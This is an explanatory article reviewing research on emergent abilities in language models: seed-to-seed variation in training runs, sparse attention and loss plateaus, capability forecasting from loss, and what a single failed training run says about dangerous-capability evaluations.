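No one appears to have tested whether the contest tasks show the same pattern across seeds. The closest attempt is *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023), which tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on ten of the tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA. Michaelov and Bergen had only one run at each size, and they acknowledge that some models may have had peculiarities that others of the same size would lack.

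*PolyPythias* covers ten seeds at three of those sizes but tests them on other benchmarks. Running the contest tasks on these models would require no new training, and Michaelov and Bergen's whole evaluation took less than 42 hours on one graphics processor. Memo Trap would be a good choice because accuracy on it already declines among small models. NeQA is less suitable because scores fell below chance only at about 10²² training operations, which by the usual estimate is more than ten times what the largest *PolyPythias* models used.

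The distractor hypothesis and the account based on shifting odds predict different results for repeated runs, at least in their simplest forms:

| | Distractor task | Shifting odds |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized runs | Nearly all choose the distractor's answer and score below chance | Some do the real task well and others fail |
| Best medium-sized runs | Worse than small models | At least as good as successful small runs |
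| Large runs | Nearly all recover | More succeed, but some may still fail |

Both accounts could also be right, if a distractor determines what a failed run learns and chance determines which runs fail. Question formation worked roughly like this: models trained on the same data learned the right rule with some random seeds and the wrong rule with others. On NeQA, some large runs of the same recipe would then account for the "not" while others missed it, and the share that missed it could rise and later fall with scale.

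For Memo Trap, the existing evidence favours a decline that affects nearly every run. McKenzie and colleagues saw very similar trends in all the model families they tested. If each large model had an even chance of avoiding the trap, five unrelated models would all fall into it only about 3 percent of the time. Michaelov and Bergen also found that accuracy on Memo Trap fell as individual models trained for longer, and fell faster in larger models. Differences in luck between runs can't cause a decline within a single run. Chance might still affect how early or how far each run declines, but only repeated runs could show this.

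For Modus Tollens, researchers would have to compare the probability of "Yes" as well as the accuracy. The right answer is always "Yes", so small differences in that probability could split nearly identical runs into two groups, as exact match can.

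## Why some runs find the solution and others do not

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, traces the difference between successful and failed runs to when a model's attention heads learn which tokens to attend to. The heads learn this at random times during training, and in some small models they don't learn it before training ends.

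### Attention heads and their patterns

At each position in a text, an attention head assigns a weight to every token so far. These weights, which form the head's attention pattern, add up to 1, and the head passes on a weighted average of information about those tokens. Early in training the weights are nearly equal, so at the 500th token, each token gets about 0.2 percent of the total weight.

An attention pattern is sparse if most of its weight falls on a few tokens. Many tasks need sparse patterns, including the induction heads task and the similar task of continuing a repeated string.

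### Ten seeds learning to copy

Benchmark scores for the *PolyPythias* models had been mostly stable across the ten seeds at each size, but Baherwani and colleagues tested the models on one ability at a time. In the main test, the prompt contains a string that ends in 9, then the same string without its last token. A model passes if it assigns the highest probability to 9 as the next token. For each run that passed at the end of training, the researchers looked for its first checkpoint that passed.

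All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. The models that succeeded learned at widely varying times, with larger ones learning earlier on average. Ten successes in ten runs don't prove that success is certain, because a true success rate of 74 percent would produce that result about 5 percent of the time.

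The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. Since probability is a continuous metric, exact-match scoring can't explain the jump. But probability can still make steady progress look sudden. If it grows tenfold every 1,000 steps, from 0.001 to 0.01 to 0.1, nearly all the visible rise comes in the last 1,000 steps. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, found that the log-probability of correct answers got halfway to its final value 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50 percent.

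Baherwani and colleagues saw similar jumps on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and identifying who receives something in a sentence about John and Mary. Even small models learned to complete the word early in training. The John and Mary task was much harder, and models from most seeds often couldn't do it even at around 124 million parameters.

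Each of these tests uses a single prompt, which makes the results look more consistent than they are. The researchers found that one model can learn different prompts for the same task at different times. When they compared several copying prompts in the largest models, only seven of the ten seeds passed on all of them. So the perfect record at 410 million parameters applies to one prompt and may not hold for copying in general.

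### Moving a pattern back in time

An attention pattern and an ability might appear together because some third change causes both. To test this, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that passed with the one just before it. They gave both the same prompt, recorded one head's attention pattern in the later model, and substituted it for the same head's pattern in the earlier model, leaving the earlier model's weights unchanged. After trying every head separately, they picked the 16 that most raised the probability of the correct token and transferred their patterns together.

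With the transferred patterns, the earlier model recovered most of the later model's performance. Transferring fewer patterns helped less, so the ability depended on several heads. On the copying task, one of these heads attended to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy.

This is causal evidence because the researchers changed only the attention patterns, and the model's answer changed. The earlier model could evidently use the right information once its heads gathered it. But a pattern that concentrates on the 9 also supplies the location of the answer. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the improvement would probably be somewhat smaller on a new one.

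The experiment moved patterns between two checkpoints of one successful run, so it shows what that run was missing just before it learned the task. It is plausible that failed runs lack the same thing, but this is harder to test by moving patterns from a successful run to a failed one, because a head that copies in one run may do something else in another.

### Two tasks with known patterns

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on two artificial tasks where they did know it.

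In the linear map task, the model receives a row of random bits and must produce a second row of the same length. Each output bit depends on whether an odd or even number of certain input bits are 1, and the model has to discover which input bits matter. The task is like the switch task of Edelman and colleagues, repeated for every output bit.

With 16 bits, three of them relevant to each output, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. Each drop came when the model learned the rule for one output bit. In one drop that the researchers examined closely, two attention heads switched together from attending almost uniformly to attending to the relevant inputs. Different seeds learned the rules in different orders and at different times.

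The number of possible sets of relevant bits helps to explain which versions were hard:

| Bits in the row | Relevant bits per output | Possible sets | Result after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 70 | Learned |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | Learned |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | Almost no progress |
| 32 | 16 | About 601 million | Not learned |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | Learned |

A model can learn to use one bit or all of them fairly easily, but learning to use about half is hardest, so sparsity alone doesn't make a pattern hard to find.

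The cellular automata task instead tests the effect of context length. A row of coloured cells changes step by step, and each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The model has to work out from earlier rows which of 256 sets of rules applies. The attention pattern it needs is simple, but models took longer to find it as the rows grew from 4 cells to 256. With 512 cells, no model made progress in 10,000 training steps. In most versions, the number of rules or colours did not affect how long the model was stuck at the start.

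The researchers then helped the models by increasing the attention scores of the relevant tokens before each head converted its scores into weights, a method from Gopalani and Hu (2025), *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* With this help, the models learned the linear map with eight relevant bits out of 16, which had been almost impossible to learn, in fewer than 1,000 steps. On cellular automata, the initial plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length.

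Finding the right tokens was clearly the main obstacle in both tasks, but the researchers designed them to make attention difficult, and the relevant positions follow a fixed layout. In ordinary language, the relevant token usually depends on what the text says, so learning may go differently.

### Why the change is sudden

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified model to explain the long wait before a sudden improvement. The model receives L tokens, only one of which matters, and has to learn both to attend to that token and to convert it into the right answer. The relevant token initially gets only 1/L of the attention, so the model learns the conversion from a very weak signal. Better attention doesn't help much until the conversion is partly right. After that, progress on either one speeds up the other.

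If w measures progress on the conversion and a measures progress on attention, both start at zero and early learning roughly follows

rate of change of w = (1 + a) / (L√d)

rate of change of a = w / (L√d)

where d is the number of values that describe each token. Progress is slow at first and then accelerates. Apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor, the wait is proportional to L√d, so doubling the length of the text roughly doubles it. In real transformers the exponents were different. When a model had to look up a symbol's partner in a list of pairs, doubling the number of pairs made the wait nearly five times as long.

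These equations are deterministic, so every run with the same L and d has the same waiting time. But when progress compounds, small initial differences can have large effects. If progress doubles every 1,000 steps, a run that starts eight times further along will reach any given point 3,000 steps earlier. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) found that waiting times differed substantially among three seeds of one recipe, and attributed this to chance in how soon a run finds one of the few directions that lead off the plateau.

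The initial weights seem to matter most on simple tasks. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found that networks with the same initial weights learned the switch task at about the same time, even when they received different random examples. Language models may be different. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared 160-million-parameter Pythia runs and found that data order may cause somewhat more variation than initial weights. However, that comparison measured which kinds of text contributed most to training, not when abilities appeared.

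### Larger models as repeated attempts

Edelman and colleagues propose that width works as a parallel search for lucky neurons. If so, one network of 1,000 neurons has the same chance of containing a lucky neuron as ten networks of 100 neurons combined. Widening a network can therefore partly replace retraining it with new seeds, and more data or longer training can partly make up for a lack of width.

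Baherwani and colleagues suggest that attention heads search in the same way. On both artificial tasks, adding heads lowered the final loss. The researchers also divided a fixed total width of 128 among 1 to 128 heads. Even heads of width 1 could learn the linear map, but they learned cellular automata more slowly, probably because each had too little room to store information about the rules.

More heads don't always help. Zucchet and colleagues found that doubling the number of heads made the wait about 12 percent longer on their task, though they didn't tune the learning rate for each size. Zhao and colleagues widened their counting models by adding heads, which made success less likely at some widths. Perhaps extra heads help more when a task requires many different patterns, as the linear map does, than when there is only one token to find.

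Extra layers can also make a model less likely to learn a task. A single-layer model reliably solved the linear map, while models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps. Deeper models did better on cellular automata with many rules. A larger model is more likely to succeed only if its additional parts help with the task.

### From waiting times to success rates

If larger models learn a task sooner, more of them will have learned it by the time training ends. Suppose that a run has the same chance of discovering the solution at every step until it succeeds. Its waiting time then follows an exponential distribution. If the mean waiting time is T and training lasts for B steps,

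share of successful runs = 1 − exp(−B / T)

The table uses invented waiting times. Its last column changes the assumption, so that the first half of the mean wait is the same for every run and only the rest is random:

| Model | Mean waiting time | Successes if the wait is fully random | Successes if half the wait is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4B | 22% | 0% |
| Medium | B | 63% | 63% |
| Large | B/3 | 95% | 99% |

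In the fully random version, the odds of success rise gradually, even though every model is large enough to solve the task and any run that learns it does so suddenly. With four times as much training, 63 percent of the small models would succeed.

The version with a fixed period is probably more realistic. Barak and colleagues recorded a million training runs to see how long networks took to learn the switch task. Some took far longer than usual, but none took much less time than was typical. If training were a purely random search, early successes would have been the most common. Instead, the network gradually strengthens the right solution long before its accuracy improves.

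Training for a fixed period makes the rise in success rates steeper and can make it look as if models need a minimum capacity. None of the small models in the last column succeed in that time, however many seeds are tried, but some would succeed if they trained for longer. To establish a true minimum, researchers would have to vary the length of training as well as the seed, or prove that the model is too small to succeed.

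The calculation shows only how the two kinds of jump could be related. Zucchet and colleagues point out that researchers often plot abilities against total computation, which depends on both model size and training time, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the jumps reported in large models.

### Late, or settled on another solution?

A run that hasn't found the solution by the end of training may just need more steps. For example, Billa stopped training a model with 151 million parameters after 18,000 steps, before it had learned to multiply two-digit numbers. Three smaller models learned this between steps 43,000 and 54,000, and another learned it at step 56,000. Counting the largest model as a failure would make the ability seem to disappear with scale.

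Runs that learn a task late may be making progress inside the network before their performance improves. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually build useful internal features while performing poorly, then suddenly master the task. Billa trained simple classifiers to predict the correct output from a model's internal values. Just before an 85-million-parameter model learned to reverse a list, it got no complete answers right, but a classifier could identify 77 percent of the correct tokens. This suggests that the model had already made some progress, though getting one token right is easier than getting a whole answer right, and the classifier does some of the learning itself.

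Other runs have settled on a different solution. In question formation, some models learned the wrong grammatical rule, which fitted every training question just as well as the right one did, so further training would do little to correct it. By contrast, repeated strings are common in ordinary text, and each one that the Pythia models without copying ability failed to predict added to their loss. A failed run is therefore more likely to be late, rather than settled on a different solution, if the training data still penalises its mistakes.

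Some runs make progress only late in training. Zucchet and colleagues trained models to find the value paired with a symbol, using examples in which the right pair often appeared several times. The models could do well by choosing the most frequent value, but this shortcut failed when every pair appeared only once. With heavy repetition, test accuracy stayed poor until late in training, when it began to rise. The researchers think the models recovered because the shortcut still failed on the few training examples without repetition.

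A model can also lose an ability during training. Billa found that Pythia with 410 million parameters reached 28 percent accuracy on a logical ordering task after 100,000 steps, then fell to 4 percent. Baherwani and colleagues checked that the abilities they studied didn't disappear once learned, but harder ones may.

Which of these possibilities is true affects whether someone with a failed run and some computation left should continue it or start a new one. If the wait is fully random, continuing the run is no better than starting again. If the run has made hidden progress, continuing is better, and if it has settled on the wrong solution, starting again with a new seed is better. Researchers could compare the two choices directly, but they would need to keep the learning rate high enough for the continued runs to change.

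### The order is steadier than the timing

Models tend to learn easy tasks before hard ones, although the timing varies between runs. Billa trained models of six sizes on eight tasks, such as copying, sorting and multiplication, and repeated the training with three seeds. For hard tasks, the step at which a model first reached sustained accuracy of 50 percent typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds. But models learned the easy tasks early and the hard ones late with every seed.

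Tasks are learned in order of difficulty when the gap in difficulty is large, but chance seems to determine the order when they are similarly hard. Copying took a few hundred steps and the hardest multiplication more than 40,000, so a delay of a few thousand steps couldn't reverse their order. In the linear map task, where all the output bits were equally difficult, the order in which they were learned changed from seed to seed.

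Models trained by different developers also learn skills in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy level on each task. The average rank correlation between two models' orders was 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. Models learned copying early, followed by changes such as making letters uppercase, then translation and harder combinations of skills.

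The agreement was much weaker when Liu and colleagues measured progress relative to each model's own best score, because a weak model can reach most of its best score without being able to do the task. Their results suggest which abilities a model is likely to learn next. But they compared different models rather than different seeds, so we can't use their results to estimate how often a run of the same recipe would fail to learn an ability.

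### How sudden discoveries add up to smooth loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a language model learns many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Networks learn the most useful ones first, and usefulness depends on how often the training text requires them. The share of predictions that need the k-th most common quantum is

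share of predictions ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. If learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the text requires it, a model that has learned the first n quanta has

loss ≈ floor + constant × n^(−α)

If each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and loss follows a power law in size.

Each discovery is sudden but has little effect on the average loss. Michaud and colleagues found an exponent α of about 0.083 for Pythia's loss. At that value, predicting the text requires the hundredth quantum only about 1/147 as often as the first. A model could therefore acquire the hundredth quantum all at once with hardly any visible change in pretraining loss.

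Two training runs could have nearly the same pretraining loss even though each lacks abilities the other has, because random differences between runs can average out in the loss, as they can in benchmark scores.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 versions of the switch task, some much more common in the training data than others. Networks learned individual versions abruptly, while their average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was noisier when they varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, possibly because the initial weights influenced which versions a network learned. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar result mathematically for a type of two-layer network, in which many abrupt improvements at different times add up to a smooth power law.

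Real language models fit this picture less well. When Michaud and colleagues measured Pythia's loss on about 10 million tokens, the loss on some tokens fell suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. The losses on individual tokens also didn't form two groups. Most predictions may draw on several quanta, or models may learn some things gradually. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that a jump on a whole task could come from one new computation or from several partial ones, so such a jump doesn't settle the question.

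## What each view implies for forecasting a larger model

The three views imply different ways for a developer to predict what a larger model will be able to do before paying for it. If the scoring rule causes the jumps, the developer should score smaller models more finely and extend the curve. If the jumps are real thresholds, the developer has to locate the threshold before any model has crossed it. If the odds of success shift with scale, the developer needs many training runs at each size, because a single run reveals little about the odds.

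### From computation to loss to score

Forecasters often predict the larger model's loss from its planned training compute, then convert that loss into a task score using a curve fitted to smaller models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried a similar two-step approach for AI agents, replacing loss with other measures, such as a rating based on people's judgements of the models. They tested their methods on results that were already known.

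In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that a continuous metric doesn't make the second step easy, at least for multiple-choice questions. This suggests that the scoring rule isn't the only source of difficulty. All three researchers behind the "mirage" paper were on the team. They measured how closely the score on each question followed training computation, across five model families and twelve benchmarks.

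A multiple-choice score takes several steps to calculate. It starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write. The researcher then divides this by the total probability of the listed options:

share of the correct option = p(correct option) / Σ p(listed option)

On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the first probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computation on about 90 percent of the questions. After the division, the correlation was that high on only 40 percent. Turning the shares into Brier scores made little difference, but turning them into all-or-nothing accuracy weakened the relationship further.

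Dividing the right option's probability by the total for all the options makes accuracy harder to forecast, because the result also depends on the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives 2 percent to the right option on a two-option question and 1 percent to the wrong one. The right option's share is two thirds. A larger model gives them 6 and 9 percent. The probability of the right answer has tripled, but its share has dropped to 40 percent, so the model now gets the question wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires predicting how probability moves among the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues think regular scaling laws for wrong answers might exist, which would make the forecast possible.

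This is a problem for the simplest version of the metric view, since the Brier score is the continuous metric that made jumps in LaMDA's results disappear. A curve can evidently be smooth on average and still be hard to predict question by question. But a weak correlation on single questions doesn't rule out a good forecast for a whole benchmark, where variations across thousands of questions partly cancel. Most of the families also had only one training run at each size, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the scatter.

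### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at how often the step from loss to score works. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier project, in which other researchers had fitted curves of the form

score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, improved in the smooth way that such a curve needs. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend.

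The 39 percent figure comes from one project's tasks and models, and it could easily be higher or lower elsewhere. Even for a single task, the trend depended on the setup. Two projects shared ten tasks, and Lourie and colleagues show three on which the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, which gave the models a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's scores showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

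The relationship between loss and benchmark score also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve on HellaSwag when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same change reversed which collection looked better. The models and their answers stayed the same in both comparisons, and only the loss measurement changed.

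Lourie, Hu and Cho recommend checking the trend for each task and setup before relying on it. This check can't detect a jump beyond the largest model tested. They also did not separate the effect of random seeds from that of scale, so it is unclear how much of the irregularity in the trends comes from luck.

### Does loss determine ability?

Forecasting would be much easier if two models with the same pretraining loss always had the same abilities. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found something close to this for models trained on the same data. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one part of the training recipe at a time. The loss on a task followed the pretraining loss according to

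task loss = K × (pretraining loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the models could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the model's size, its context length or the optimizer settings hardly moved it, and even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, had only a small effect.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues mainly report averages over several benchmarks, where differences in single abilities can cancel out. Their result therefore may not contradict the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which the runs formed one group when compared by training loss but several when compared by loss on MMLU.

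In one comparison, a Mamba model and a transformer of nearly the same size, trained on the same educational web text, both reached a pretraining loss of 2.90. Their losses on HellaSwag were almost equal, at 3.01 and 3.02, but on the easier ARC questions they were 5.27 and 5.73. Because the models differ in design and not just in random seed, this gap doesn't measure luck between training runs. It does show that models with equal pretraining loss can still differ on a single benchmark, and they could differ more on a single ability within it.

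Predicting a model's loss on a task also isn't enough to predict when the model will start to succeed at it. The formula fitted a Mamba model's loss on ARC Challenge well, even though the model's accuracy never rose above chance.

In their later study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues rely on a stronger claim, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. They claim that models with equal perplexity on the same data have the same capabilities, even if nobody can predict what those capabilities are. The evidence supports this for average performance. To test it for single abilities, researchers would have to take many models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, match them on pretraining loss and compare them on narrow tasks.

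### Finding a threshold before any model crosses it

On the threshold view, a larger model's abilities are hard to forecast because all the available models may score at chance, and chance-level scores don't show how far away the turning point is. Du and colleagues could place the turning point on MMLU at a loss of about 2.2 because some of their models had passed it.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got around this by training weak models on the task itself. Fine-tuned models also stayed near a floor and then improved, but they began to improve at a higher loss, when the underlying model was weaker. The more examples the researchers used for fine-tuning, the earlier the improvement began. They described each curve as

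score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

where B is the floor, A is the slope after the turning point, and E is the loss at which the turning point comes. They then modelled how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The forecast of where a model will begin to succeed without fine-tuning comes from fitting k, α and C to the fine-tuned models, then reducing D to the few solved examples in an ordinary prompt.

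They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an openly released family of models. They made the forecasts from checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which were at or very near chance, and checked them against the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the forecast came within 0.1 of the true turning point in loss. They then removed the stronger checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecast:

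| Test | Computation at the jump, relative to the strongest model used in the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These forecasts predict a jump from models that hadn't made it, which Wei had said no smooth metric was known to do. But they don't reach very far. Snell and colleagues contrast their factor of four with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, though OpenAI's task was one where smaller models already had some success.

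An error of 0.1 in loss can also mean a large error in predicted model size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which Meta's Llama 2 models almost always failed. They forecast that success would begin at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in loss could make the predicted size wrong by a factor of nearly three. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta didn't train a larger Llama 2.

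All the checkpoints behind each OpenLLaMA forecast came from a single pretraining run. Snell and colleagues justify this by noting that models of different sizes perform alike at the same loss. That is true of their data, but the data again include only one run per size. If another run of the 3-billion-parameter recipe had produced a model that hadn't learned something the task requires, fine-tuning that model might have given a different turning point. The forecast's error range doesn't include this variation between runs.

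### The price of forecasting odds

If training runs split into successes and failures, a forecaster has to predict both the chance that a run of the larger model succeeds and how well the successful runs do. A forecast of the average alone could be correct and still describe a model that the training recipe almost never produces.

Estimating the chance of success takes many runs. If n independent runs succeed with probability p, the standard error of the observed share is

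standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The table gives this error for p = 0.5. Its last column gives the highest chance of success that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, when every run fails:

| Runs | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Highest plausible chance after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3% |

If 5 of 10 training runs produce the capability, the result is compatible with a true chance anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. With 50 of 100, the range is still about 0.4 to 0.6.

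Extending the trend to a larger model magnifies these errors. Suppose that 20 percent of runs succeed at one size and 40 percent at the next. The odds have risen from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 2.67. If they rise by the same factor again, 64 percent of runs will succeed at the third size. But if these shares come from 10 runs at each size, sampling error alone gives a forecast range of about 8 to 97 percent, which is too wide to be useful. With 100 runs at each size, the range is 41 to 82 percent. The calculation also assumes that the odds keep rising by the same factor, which they may not. In the counting models, the odds fell with width before they recovered.

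Rare successes also leave a forecaster with almost no data for predicting how well a larger model's successful runs will do. If 20 percent of runs succeed, ten runs will produce two successes on average, and there is an 11 percent chance that they will produce none.

A few hundred training runs are practical for tiny models that train in minutes, but usually not for language models. Training a model a hundred times takes as much computation as training the large model once, if each run needs one hundredth of the large model's computation.

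### Cheaper substitutes

Researchers can save money by repeating only part of the training. Zhao and colleagues, for example, reset the top of a pretrained Qwen model and retrained it with different seeds. Researchers could also start several runs from one early checkpoint and give each the remaining text in a different order. Neither method measures random variation from the part of training that the runs share. If the initial weights decide whether a model learns an ability, all the branches might succeed or fail together, which would make the estimated odds more extreme than the true odds.

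Researchers can also get more information out of each run. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast a model's accuracy over the rest of its training. The network uses the accuracies from the first 20 percent of the run and the model's probabilities for 256,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues kept the token probabilities separate because two models with the same average loss can distribute their errors differently, which may reflect different abilities.

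Across 66 tasks, the forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. Curves that relate accuracy to average loss were off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true future losses. The method also worked on model families it had not been trained on, including models with up to 12 billion parameters, though the largest in its training data had 1 billion. Much of the improvement came from the early accuracies. On MMLU, a version of the network without token probabilities had an average error of 2.11 points, against 2.02 for the full version. On HellaSwag, the token probabilities helped more, cutting the error from 0.92 to 0.51 points.

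A small average error can hide a missed jump. If a forecast were off by 1 point on 65 tasks and by 60 points on the last one, the average error would be only 1.9 points. The developer must also pay for the first fifth of the run before getting a forecast, so the method can help decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start it. It is not yet known how well the method would forecast an ability that shows no sign of appearing in that first fifth.

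### Splits after pretraining

The later stages of training take less compute than pretraining, so researchers can repeat them more often, and they have found clear splits between runs. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned nine language models to detect made-up answers to questions. They trained each model 59 times on each of four amounts of data, for 2,124 runs. They counted a run as a failure if its balanced accuracy was below 0.70. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true answers and the accuracy on made-up ones, so guessing would score 0.50.

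With 2,000 training examples, most runs of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 scored below 0.70, several of them close to chance. The average was 0.884, though almost no run got that score. The seed also determined which examples each run received, so the weights and the order of the data may not explain all of the difference.

Larger models sometimes failed more often than smaller ones. With 500 examples, the smaller version of BERT never failed in 59 runs, while the larger one failed 11 times. RoBERTa showed the opposite pattern, with 46 failures for the smaller version and 13 for the larger. A forecast based on only one of these families would have got the direction wrong for the other.

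The recipe and the data mattered at least as much. For Mistral-7B, a more recent model with 7 billion parameters, longer training, a lower learning rate and several other changes reduced the failure rate from 21 to 2 percent. The small BERT model that had never failed did fail in 20 of 29 runs when Choi and colleagues trained it to check dialogue instead. A failure rate measured on one task is therefore a poor forecast of the rate on another.

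People who reuse such recipes have no way to know these rates. Choi and colleagues examined the public descriptions of 300 fine-tuned models, and none reported how often training fails. They propose that developers publish the number of runs, the number of failures and an upper limit on the failure rate. When no run has failed, the limit at 90 percent confidence is

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.1^(1/n)

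If five runs all finish without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 37 percent, the upper limit at 90 percent confidence. It takes 22 runs without a failure to bring that limit below 10 percent. For the small BERT model, 59 runs took less than seven minutes.

Some recipes in this study had typical scores just above 0.70, so ordinary variation pushed many runs below it, and those failures don't form a separate group. RoBERTa-large is more convincing evidence of a separate group because its failed runs scored far below the successful ones.

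Training runs can also split into successes and failures in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, O'Keeffe (2026) trained a small network to solve equations one step at a time. On a set of 10,000 training equations, no run ended with a score between 0.10 and 0.27. Three of five runs with the standard method succeeded, and the other two stalled. The successful runs' scores varied widely, from 0.27 to 0.83.

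O'Keeffe traced the difference to which equations each run solved during training. Successful runs solved a mixture of types. In stalled runs, at least 85 percent of the solutions came from one easy type, and on new equations the network tended to repeat the same step or alternate between two. A stalled run differs from one that only needs more time, because the rewards keep strengthening what the network already does.

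A new way of choosing the practice equations raised the number of successes to six out of eight, but the improvement could easily be due to chance. O'Keeffe estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 seeds per method. The study also enlarged the set of equations rather than the network, so it can't show how the odds change with model size.

Both studies are small compared with the training of a leading model, but they reveal a gap in forecasts based on pretraining loss, which don't account for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each had an independent 90 percent chance of giving a model what it needed for an ability, only about 73 percent of finished models would have that ability.

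### One failed run and dangerous abilities

Suppose a company trains one large model, tests it thoroughly, and finds no sign that it can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. The result is good evidence about that model, which is what the company needs before releasing it. It is much weaker evidence about whether the same training recipe would produce the capability in another run. A recipe that produced it in 95 percent of runs would still fail to produce it in one run out of 20, on average.

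How much the failure should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. Suppose they considered two possibilities equally likely: the recipe never produces the ability, or it produces the ability in half of training runs. After one failure, the second possibility still has a probability of one third. After five independent failures, that would fall to 3 percent, but nobody trains a leading model five times to test this.

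Other companies may in effect repeat the training run. If a recipe produces the ability in 30 percent of runs and five companies each train one model with similar recipes, the chance that at least one model will have the ability is 83 percent. If the first company's model lacked it, that result would then have falsely reassured the others.

A failed test can also understate what the tested model can do. Snell and colleagues found that models which did no better than chance when prompted could do better after fine-tuning on the task, sometimes with only a few hundred examples. They don't know whether fine-tuning teaches the ability or brings out one the model already had, but the difference hardly matters to someone worried about misuse. An evaluator should therefore fine-tune the model more than once before concluding that it is safe. If fine-tuning fails by bad luck in one run out of five,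 as with RoBERTa-large, three independent attempts will all fail for that reason less than 1 percent of the time.

Finding a model with the ability is more informative than finding one without it, because a single success proves that the recipe can produce the ability at that size, whatever the odds. Developers can look for such models without new training by testing the smaller versions and abandoned runs they already have.

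It is unknown how much this variation between runs matters for the largest models. Repeated pretraining runs of models with a billion or more parameters have mostly scored alike, but nobody has measured how often a dangerous ability appears across repeated runs of a leading model. If the ability goes from almost never appearing to almost always appearing within a small range of model sizes, a single run outside that range will usually show whether other runs at the same size would produce it.
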